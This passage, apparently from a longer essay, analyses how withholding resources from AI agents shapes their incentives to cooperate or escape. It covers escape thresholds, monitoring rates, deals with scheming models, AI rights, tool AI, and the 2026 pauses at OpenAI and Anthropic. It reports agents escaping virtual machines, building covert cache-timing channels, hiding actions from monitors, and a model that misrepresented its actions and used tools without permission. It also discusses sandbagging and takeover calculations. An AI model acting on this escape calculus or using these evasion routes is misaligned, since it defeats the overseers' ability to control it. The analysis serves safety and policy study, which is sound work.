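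Suppose a successful escape is worth 100 to the agent (T) and a failed one is worth 0 (F). If the manager gives the agent a few machines for its own purposes, cooperating might be worth 10 to it, and it tries to escape only if its chance of success is above 10%. If the manager takes the machines away and the value of cooperating drops to 1, the threshold drops to 1%. An agent with a 5% chance of success would cooperate before the cut and try to escape after it.

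But the agent might also use those machines to escape. If they raise its chance of success from 0.5% to 15%, it will attempt escape when given them, because 15% is above the 10% threshold, but not when denied them, because 0.5% is below the 1% threshold that applies without them.

| Chance of success without the machines | Chance with them | If the manager denies them | If the manager supplies them |
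|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 0.5% | 15% | Cooperates | Tries to escape |
| 5% | 5% | Tries to escape | Cooperates |
| 5% | 15% | Tries to escape | Tries to escape |

The manager doesn't know these numbers and can only estimate which row applies. It is safer to supply things the agent values but cannot use to escape, such as computing time on machines with no network connection.

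Under this formula, denying an agent everything backfires because it makes any chance of escape worth taking. If the agent expects the manager to shut it down whatever it does, C equals F and the threshold is zero.

### Restricting options and shaping incentives

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith distinguishes between restricting an AI's options for going rogue and shaping its incentives in other ways. Restricting options means blocking routes to a successful escape or making them less likely to work. Other incentive shaping mostly means making cooperation more attractive. Cutting an AI's budget restricts its options, but it can also make cooperation less attractive.

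In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI can copy itself out of a lab if five bad actions go unnoticed, and overseers check one action in a thousand. Its chance of success is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If the overseers check actions at random and always recognise a bad one, they have to check about 37% of actions to lower this chance to 10%, and about 60% to lower it to 1%. So an operator who cuts the value of cooperating from 10 to 1 has to check many more actions to deter the same agent.

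Overseers may also fail to recognise a bad action. Carlsmith thinks this is the main difficulty with restricting the options of very capable systems, which may find strategies that people cannot anticipate or detect. He is therefore more hopeful about using both approaches on earlier, weaker systems.

Another way to deter an agent is to make failure worse for it. If F were −50 instead of 0, the threshold for an agent that values cooperating at 1 would rise from 1% to 34%. Carlsmith is very wary of this, partly because how we treat AI systems might matter morally, and partly because powerful agents that threaten each other could do enormous damage if they carried out their threats. He is more open to withdrawing a benefit meant to encourage cooperation. Hurting a plumber who tries to steal from you is very different from no longer paying him.

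### The case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, a capable misaligned AI has almost nothing to lose. The company that made it owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Threatening the AI with fines or other punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

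In one model, humans and AIs play a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is any attempt to disempower people permanently.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the AIs do, humans get more by attacking (1,000 rather than 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if they don't). The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

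Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to solve the problem. Under such a right, humans could still make the AIs work for them. The AIs would accept this only if they got more than the 1,000 they would get from fighting, and humans would prefer it to leaving the AIs alone only if they kept more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 could be split into 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans, but no split of 3,999 would work. Everything the right gives the AIs also comes at human expense, so the AIs would have reason to expect humans to withdraw it later.

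Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They illustrate the effect with a sale in which the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so neither risks trading. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

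A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be useless, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. One proposal relies instead on a long series of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each bargain makes both sides a little richer, and a side that attacked would lose all future ones. Property serves a different purpose in the A-corp, where it gives courts something to seize.

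Even then, peace is not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that with trade the game becomes a "stag hunt", in which cooperation is best if the other side cooperates and attacking is best if the other side attacks. For example, let trade make peace worth 8,000 to each side and leave the other payoffs unchanged. If the AIs think humans will attack with probability *q*, they do better to cooperate when

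8,000(1 − *q*) > 5,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q*

which holds as long as *q* is below 75%. If peace were worth only 5,500, the limit would be about 33%. The more both sides gain from trade, the more suspicion the peace can survive. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would also reduce the suspicion, because it would show that people intend to cooperate.

### Replies to the case for rights

The most obvious objection is that an AI with money could buy what it needs to defeat people, as in the second row of the earlier table. Salib and Goldstein answer by considering AI systems with different levels of power. They argue that rights make no difference if a system is strong enough to overpower humanity: "We are dead either way." They think a weak system poses little danger with or without rights. If a system needs only some extra resources to become dangerous, they say it probably isn't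 weak, because it could also get resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet.

This answer seems incomplete because a system without property rights might fail to persuade anyone to give it resources, especially if operators are careful, whereas a system with property rights can earn money and keep it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest making the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. That would help, but somebody would have to work out what each purchase was for, which is hard for something as versatile as computing power.

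A second objection is that trade may only postpone an attack. An AI that expects to grow stronger can cooperate while its chance of winning is low, save its earnings, and attack once its chance is high enough. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a strong party loses a lot by going to war. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. But if the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from fighting, and people would have to leave it more than that to keep the peace.

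Salib and Goldstein accept that the model also doesn't describe present AI systems, which they consider too weak for real strategic competition because people can turn them off. If people can switch off an AI at almost no loss to themselves and it cannot retaliate, there is no dilemma for rights to solve. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems of roughly human ability, which could do serious damage but could also lose a conflict with people. Somebody would have to recognise when systems had reached that stage. Hoel and Aguirre would add that people might not be able to take such rights back afterwards.

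### Paying an AI to reveal its goals

Developers could offer an AI a deal without waiting for the law to change. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed this in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), where a "schemer" is an AI that secretly works against its developers. The paper opens with a hypothetical scenario set in March 2028, in which AI agents have taken over software engineering at a leading lab and a more capable model is on the way. In this scenario, the safety team cannot tell whether the current model is scheming.

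The team could offer the model a reward for admitting that it is misaligned and helping with the next model. In *Linkpost* (Buck, 2025), Shlegeris concedes that an AI strong enough to take over probably wouldn't want such a deal, but says that an early schemer might have no other good option. If a takeover attempt had a 2% chance of success, then under the values used above, any offer worth more than 2 to the schemer would be better than an attempt.

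The offer has to be something the AI wants, and a schemer may be hiding what that is. Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as limited control over a secure group of computers. Researchers could also store a copy of the model and reward it once they have better ways of finding out what it wants.

Developers also need to know that the payment gets them something. A model that says it has been underperforming on purpose can prove it by doing the task properly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence, because an admission alone would not convince sceptics. The commenter adds that researchers could treat a model's acceptance of a deal as evidence of scheming and use it to find training methods that make scheming less likely.

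The size of the offer needed to deter an AI from attempting a takeover depends on how quickly its desires are satisfied. Take an AI that values resources in exact proportion to their amount. If owning everything is worth 100 to it, an offer of 1% of the world's resources is worth 1 and deters an attempt only if the attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. If another AI gets 90 of its possible 100 points from that first 1%, the same offer deters it up to a 90% chance of success. The commenter thinks the case for deals is extremely strong because some schemers may be of the second kind. However, Carlsmith points out that an AI this easy to satisfy may already expect to get most of what it wants by cooperating, in which case the offer adds little.

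Researchers have begun to test offers on current models. Carlsmith cites experiments by Greenblatt and Fish, who offered Claude a deal, and by Finlinson and West.

### Why the AI has to believe the offer

An AI will discount an offer it doubts. If cooperating is worth 10 with the promised payment and 1 without it, and the AI thinks there is a 30% chance of payment, cooperating is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

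The escape threshold is then 3.7% rather than 10%, even if the developers fully intend to pay.

Carlsmith distinguishes between keeping a promise to an AI and giving the AI enough evidence that the promise will be kept. A lab can usually keep a promise about how it will treat a model next week, but it is much harder to guarantee that a model will own something in twenty years, when the lab may have new managers or no longer exist.

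A model has trouble getting good evidence that an offer is genuine, because developers control almost everything it sees during testing and often use that control to mislead it. They invent companies, emails and opportunities to misbehave. Some have made offers they didn't honour. In an experiment on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour, Anthropic offered to deploy a model and let it spend at least three fifths of its time coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal. Carlsmith's understanding is that Anthropic did not follow through.

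Fake opportunities help developers catch a misaligned model, but they also give it a reason to dismiss a genuine offer as another test. Carlsmith suggests that developers set aside a communication channel that they never use to deceive a model. They could also put their commitments into public records that are hard to fake. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding part of the problem by choosing deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term.

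In ordinary work, too, denying an agent resources for reasons unrelated to its conduct can weaken later attempts to influence it. If the server agent's manager promises extra machines for good conduct and then cancels them when money is short, the agent has less reason to believe the next promise.

### Withholding what humans produce

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* whether people could still influence an artificial superintelligence (ASI) too strong for them to punish. Thompson imagines an ASI that does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own.

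He begins with a weaker ASI that governments can still punish for stealing, for example by capping its electricity and compute or cutting off its internet access. The threat is credible only if carrying it out harms people less than tolerating the theft would. If the server agent takes $5,000 in credits and cutting it off would cost the company $50,000, the manager will probably let it keep them, and the agent can predict this.

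Thompson then considers cases where the ASI is steadily harder to restrain. If people can flee to a rival ASI, the first ASI does better by taking only part of their zinc so that they stay. If they cannot flee, an ASI that will rule them for a long time still has a reason to tax them rather than take everything, because people with nothing left will produce less.

In Thompson's hardest case, the ASI has only one opportunity to take zinc and no lasting interest in human production. People can still limit their production to what they need to live on. The ASI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it may be willing to pay for it in advance. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

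The following numbers fit his assumptions:

| What people produce | ASI steals | ASI trades | ASI ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large surplus | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Only enough to live on | 1 | 10β | 6 |

β is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the ASI values zinc it will receive later compared with zinc it gets now. If people produce a surplus, the ASI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is almost nothing to steal. The ASI then pays in advance if 10β is at least 6, so β has to be at least 0.6. A less patient ASI ignores them.

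Producers in this model don't need to organise a strike to hold back output, because each of them would lose any surplus and so has a reason not to make one. Getting a good price is harder, because the ASI can offer advances to whichever producers will accept the least.

The model depends most on the ASI needing human labour. Thompson defends this with the economic idea of comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also rely on. Even if an ASI is better than people at everything, its time may be too valuable to spend on simple work. If an hour of its computing time earns $1,000 in research, and a person will do maintenance that would take it an hour for $30, it gains $970 by hiring the person. But if the ASI could earn $2,000 from the land and energy that person needs to live, it would do better to take those resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that a shortage of something like energy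 could end the gains from trade in this way.

Thompson argues an ASI would probably be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. Patience would make future human output more valuable to it, but would also make it more worthwhile to spend years building machines that replace human workers. If those machines raised the value of ignoring people from 6 to 11, no value of β would make the ASI pay people. Thompson says people might then bribe a self-sufficient ASI to limit the damage it does, though it isn't clear what they could offer.

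In the model, zinc also exists only if people produce it. But the ore is already in the ground, and an ASI with its own mining equipment wouldn't need people to extract it. If it did need workers, it could force them to work rather than pay them. Thompson discusses enslavement and argues that a patient ASI would feed and educate its human workers and give them medical care because this would raise their output. That may be true, but those workers would have no control over the ASI. His model gives reasons why an ASI might not destroy people, but it doesn't show that they could correct or stop it.

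### How much weight incentives can bear

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues assess how much confidence different arguments could give, and rate incentive arguments as weak to moderate at best.

The main problem with arguments about how denial changes an AI's reasons to cooperate is that they depend on assumptions about what the AI wants, which developers can rarely establish. The arguments also require that the AI behave as though it has preferences and that developers keep its weights secure. Even if these conditions hold, a strongly superhuman system could probably get around the incentives by taking the resources and avoiding detection.

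Clymer and colleagues are slightly more positive about training an AI to maximise a number that developers control. The number might be 0.9 by default, rise to as much as 1 if the AI completes a task, and fall to 0 if developers catch it attempting something unacceptable. A successful attempt brings at most 1, so the AI tries only if its chance of getting caught is below 10%. As with Bostrom's reward tokens, the arithmetic is easy, but developers would have to show that the AI actually pursues the number.

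They rate paying an AI in money, leisure or computing power lower, as weak or, at best, weak to moderate. An AI that wants to change the world dramatically might care little about such payments, and it could use some of them to cause harm. But they still think the payments would reduce the risk, because a catastrophe would then require an AI whose goals were both misaligned and hard to satisfy.

Payments give an AI like that little reason to cooperate. If cooperating is worth only 1 to it even after the operator has paid, and a successful takeover is worth 100, the operator has to catch more than 99 attempts in 100 to deter it, which means relying almost entirely on security.

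## Why operators keep supplying useful systems

Even a limit that no agent can break may not last, because the operator can lift it. If the limit slows down a website, its manager notices the delay every day but never finds out which accidents the limit prevented. The pressure to lift the limit would be weaker if a system that needs no resources could do the same work.

### Tools that only give advice

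In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a "tool" rather than an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows the calculation to a person, who decides what to do. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. He thought such a program has no reason to trick anybody.

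A tool version of the server agent might display "rent twelve more machines before 6 p.m." and leave the renting to the manager. It would need no budget or passwords, so the operator would have little to withhold.

Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect AIs that act to win out over AIs that only advise. The first is economic. People who ask for directions want to get somewhere, so a system that drives them there is worth more to them than one that describes the route. Waiting for human decisions also slows a fast system down. If those decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

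Waiting for approval matters more as the software improves. Suppose the server agent takes nine minutes to work out what it needs and the manager takes one minute to approve it. Skipping the approval would save 10% of the time. If a new model does the same work in 54 seconds, the whole process takes 114 seconds, and skipping the approval would save 53% of that time.

The person may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

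Gwern's second reason is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard question and which experiment to run next. For example, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. Gwern adds that an agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

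This second reason weakens the case for denial less than the first. Most of the actions on Gwern's list, such as deciding how long to think, take place inside the computer and don't require a bank account. Language models also get much of their ability from training to predict a fixed body of text, during which they choose nothing, so a mostly passive system might be very capable. But its operator could fairly easily turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software and telling it to keep going.

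The server tool might even recommend that the manager hand over the password, and that advice might well be correct. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that has to find the best plan using only its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious non-agentic system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

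Scientist AI could help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety. Having no goals might not make it much less useful for this work. It could propose an explanation for a failed experiment and estimate how likely it is to be correct, though someone would still have to order the materials and run the next experiment.

Bengio and colleagues would also use it as a guardrail on agents that other people build despite the risks. Before the server agent deleted a disk, for example, the guardrail could estimate the chance of serious harm and block the deletion if the chance was too high. Because the company would keep its agent, much of Gwern's economic argument would no longer apply.

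A guardrail still costs money, which a rival can save by doing without one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power of the activity it covers. This is a rough guide to the cost, since that monitoring uses ordinary AI systems rather than Scientist AI. Many operators would probably accept such an increase more readily than having a manager approve every step.

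Developers may also find it hard to keep goals out of a capable system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. If that is right, developers need to train a Scientist AI differently as well as give it a different job.

### What an operator loses with a tool

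Many tasks need no agency at all. A system can translate a contract, classify an X-ray or forecast next month's traffic without any money, and denying it money costs its operator nothing. Other tasks depend on at least one of three things:

| What the system has | Work that depends on it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: it keeps working from one step to the next | Watching a website overnight, or finishing a software project that takes days | Somebody has to start each step |
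| A budget | Renting machines during a surge in traffic | Each purchase waits for a person |
| Access | Repairing a broken server, or correcting customer records | Somebody makes each change by hand |

The server agent needs all three, and so do most of the jobs that companies want agents for. A tool could still do the planning, but the company would have to pay someone to follow the tool's instructions in the middle of the night.

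In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a compromise that he calls a "leash", although the AI itself would enforce it (Schulman 2023, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*). The AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and quiz them.

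The cost of requiring human approval for consequential actions depends mostly on which actions count as consequential. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a proper approval takes ten minutes. Approving everything would occupy about 208 people working eight hours each. If only one action in a hundred needs approval, the work takes slightly more than two people. A company that wants to save money therefore has a reason to keep narrowing the definition, through changes that need not look reckless individually.

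Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop limits on AI because they slow things down. He was more worried about the opposite failure, where groups lobby regulators to keep AI out of jobs it could do well. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which he said still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. A limit can therefore survive because it protects somebody's income, whether or not it keeps people in control.

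### Two competing firms

Suppose two hosting firms each decide whether to restrict their agents or grant them more money and access. The following payoffs combine profit with the value each firm places on safety:

| | Firm B restricts | Firm B grants |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restricts | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A grants | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model. Whatever its rival does, a firm gets 1 more by granting (4 rather than 3 if the rival doesn't grant, 2 rather than 1 if it does). Both firms therefore grant and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither granted.

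A penalty above 1 for granting makes restricting the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, granting brings 2.5 if the rival restricts, compared with 3 for restricting, and 0.5 if the rival grants, compared with 1. Both firms then restrict, and neither pays the penalty. If a regulator catches only one violation in four, the fine has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

The risk of an accident can also work as a penalty. If granting creates a 10% chance of an accident that costs 12, the expected cost is 1.2, and a firm that bears all of it will restrict even if no law requires it. If other people bear half the damage, the firm's expected cost falls to 0.6, so it grants. Others bore some of the damage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

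Firms that compete for years may be able to restrict without a penalty. Suppose they play every month, and each values next month's payoff at δ times this month's, where δ is between 0 and 1. Each firm restricts until it discovers that the other has started granting, and then grants for good. A firm that secretly grants gets 4 a month until its rival notices *k* months later, and 2 a month after that. Restricting, at 3 a month, is at least as good if

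δᵏ ≥ 1/2

With δ at 0.9, the arrangement holds if the rival notices within six months and fails if the rival takes seven. Outsiders can hardly see how much access a company gives the agents it uses internally, so the arrangement probably needs inspectors.

These payoffs apply only where extra access improves the product. Otherwise, a firm gains nothing by granting that access, and there is no dilemma. The game is most relevant to agents like the server agent, which do better work with more machines.

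### Losing control through useful delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control to AI even if no AI seeks power and AI abilities improve only gradually. Firms, governments and individuals would hand over more and more tasks because AI does them better or more cheaply, and those who refused would lose out to those who agreed.

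Economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger reason is that these systems cannot function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A café's customers can pay for their coffee mainly because somebody needs their work.

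A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators has reasons to educate them and listen to them. Those reasons weaken if the state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why the change would be hard to stop. An operator can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for human workers but face few comparable rules for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which makes AI more necessary. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

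In relative disempowerment, people stay rich and may get richer, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This argument is awkward for denial because most limits on agents guard against an agent that tries to get around them. In this scenario, the server agent stays within its cap on machines every month. The manager raises the cap after each surge in traffic and never lowers it, because nobody complains about having too many machines. After a few years, the agent also chooses the suppliers and forecasts the budget, and no employee could check its figures.

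One reply is that AI systems that do what their owners want could help those owners stay in charge. For example, a manager could ask an agent to warn them when the company becomes too dependent on it. This would help a company that wants to know, but the company would still have competitors, and a loyal agent also helps it beat them. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual human disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

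Another reply is that people can live off what they own rather than by working. If AI systems cannot own property, all the profits legally belong to people, and shareholders can dismiss managers who ignore them. This makes absolute disempowerment less likely for shareholders. It does less for people who own nothing, and shareholders who can't understand what the company does don't have much control even though they can vote.

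*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That seems a real weakness, because mass unemployment or a series of serious accidents might lead voters to stop the process long before it was irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the people who would need to act would already have less economic and political influence, but this depends on how early the unemployment or accidents begin.

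The argument is also about something that has never happened. Labour's share of US income stayed near 60% as electricity and computers spread. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. Nobody can test that claim on past data. A large and lasting fall in labour's share would support it, and continued stability as AI systems improve would count against it.

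### How much people already delegate

Businesses are giving agents more work. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Companies therefore seem willing to delegate before they can show a profit from it, which could reflect competitive pressure or ordinary optimism about a new technology.

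The fastest change may be inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. The agents rarely did high-level planning, but they had taken over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, and staff were turning to those teams less. A support team with fewer requests is likely to shrink, which would make the agents harder to withdraw later.

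Payment companies are making it easier to give agents money. Visa and Mastercard both announced payment programmes for AI agents in April 2025. Google followed that September with its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" that records what an agent may buy. A mandate can be a good limit because it can allow one purchase without giving the agent access to a whole bank account. It also removes much of the inconvenience that used to discourage people from letting software spend their money. Similarly, Delaware's proposal for AI-managed companies would add supervision while making it easier to delegate a whole business.

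These figures don't measure loss of control, because a company can delegate a great deal and still be able to take the work back. It would have to try running without its agents to find out whether it can, and few companies have a commercial reason to do that.

### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI withheld computing power, tools and internet access from its own models several times because of safety problems, and each time it soon resumed supplying them.

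The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed scaling. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

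OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the engineers' time and the cost of delaying research, which was probably the larger loss.

The second pause began around 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it used a configuration error to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use with tools for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier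 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. It had left a few services with limited internet connections for purposes such as logging. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped the virtual machines meant to isolate them. Others found a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

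An outside review gives some reason for caution about the monitors. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Since the pause ended, OpenAI has trained its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not explain which improvements would lead it to restore access. OpenAI replaced the internet with an "offline world" of stored web pages and said that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

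This suggests that a developer will accept a strict limit if it can find a good substitute for what it withholds. A substitute is much harder to find for customers, who want agents to book real flights and edit real files. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models gain broader access once they are deployed, when the company relies more on their alignment and on other controls. The strictest limit therefore applies before deployment, when no customer is waiting for the agent to finish a job.

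### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also held back a whole product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people expected a major improvement, especially in doing tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier versions did and used outside tools without asking for permission. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the model had overcome an earlier problem with "laziness".

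Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) that the company has to balance keeping a model within the scope of its project with making sure it doesn't neglect its task, even when it meets obstacles. An agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but annoying, while one that never stops will sometimes use somebody else's account to get past an obstacle. Customers notice immediately when an agent stops too often, which gives a developer a commercial reason to err towards one that stops too rarely.

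OpenAI kept the base model for further training. On 17 November, nearly two months after shelving version 6.1, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. Anthropic had launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI thus gave up several weeks of sales from an improved product while its main rival was still releasing new models.

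That counts against the simple version of the two-firm game, in which a firm always grants. The risk to OpenAI's reputation from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra may have been unusually high, since the Hugging Face attack was recent and OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its safety checks. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have waited a year, or would have waited at all without those events. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop developing systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

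### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its own work, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor and the publication Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new position follows the logic of the two-firm game. A firm that restricts alone gets a payoff of 1 while its rival gets 4, so a firm that promises to restrict whatever its rival does can lose a lot. A firm with a long lead risks much less by waiting. But if two equally advanced developers both adopt the new position, neither pauses, even when both consider their safeguards inadequate.

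Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, which is a small restriction on work that Claude increasingly leads.

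According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted Anthropic to delay the model. The company had found more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and used the delay to work on fixing them. It also moved over 100 more employees to safety projects. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but investors did not seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8%. One day's trading can have many causes, and the company had gone public only eleven days earlier. Still, if investors see caution as good management, a company that restricts alone may do better than it does in the game.

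The delay does not restore the pledge, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it can choose differently next time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, TheZvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests but says that at other times it doesn't. TheZvi also objects that a company that races to build superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race.

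*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei wants a law that would require them to. Regulators could block a release or an internal training run if the risk was unacceptable. That would be a much larger penalty than the game requires, which is 1. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so that a company could not secretly relax its limits for months.

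A US law would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that US models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every US developer waited six weeks and Chinese developers did not slow down, that lead would shrink by about an eighth to a quarter.
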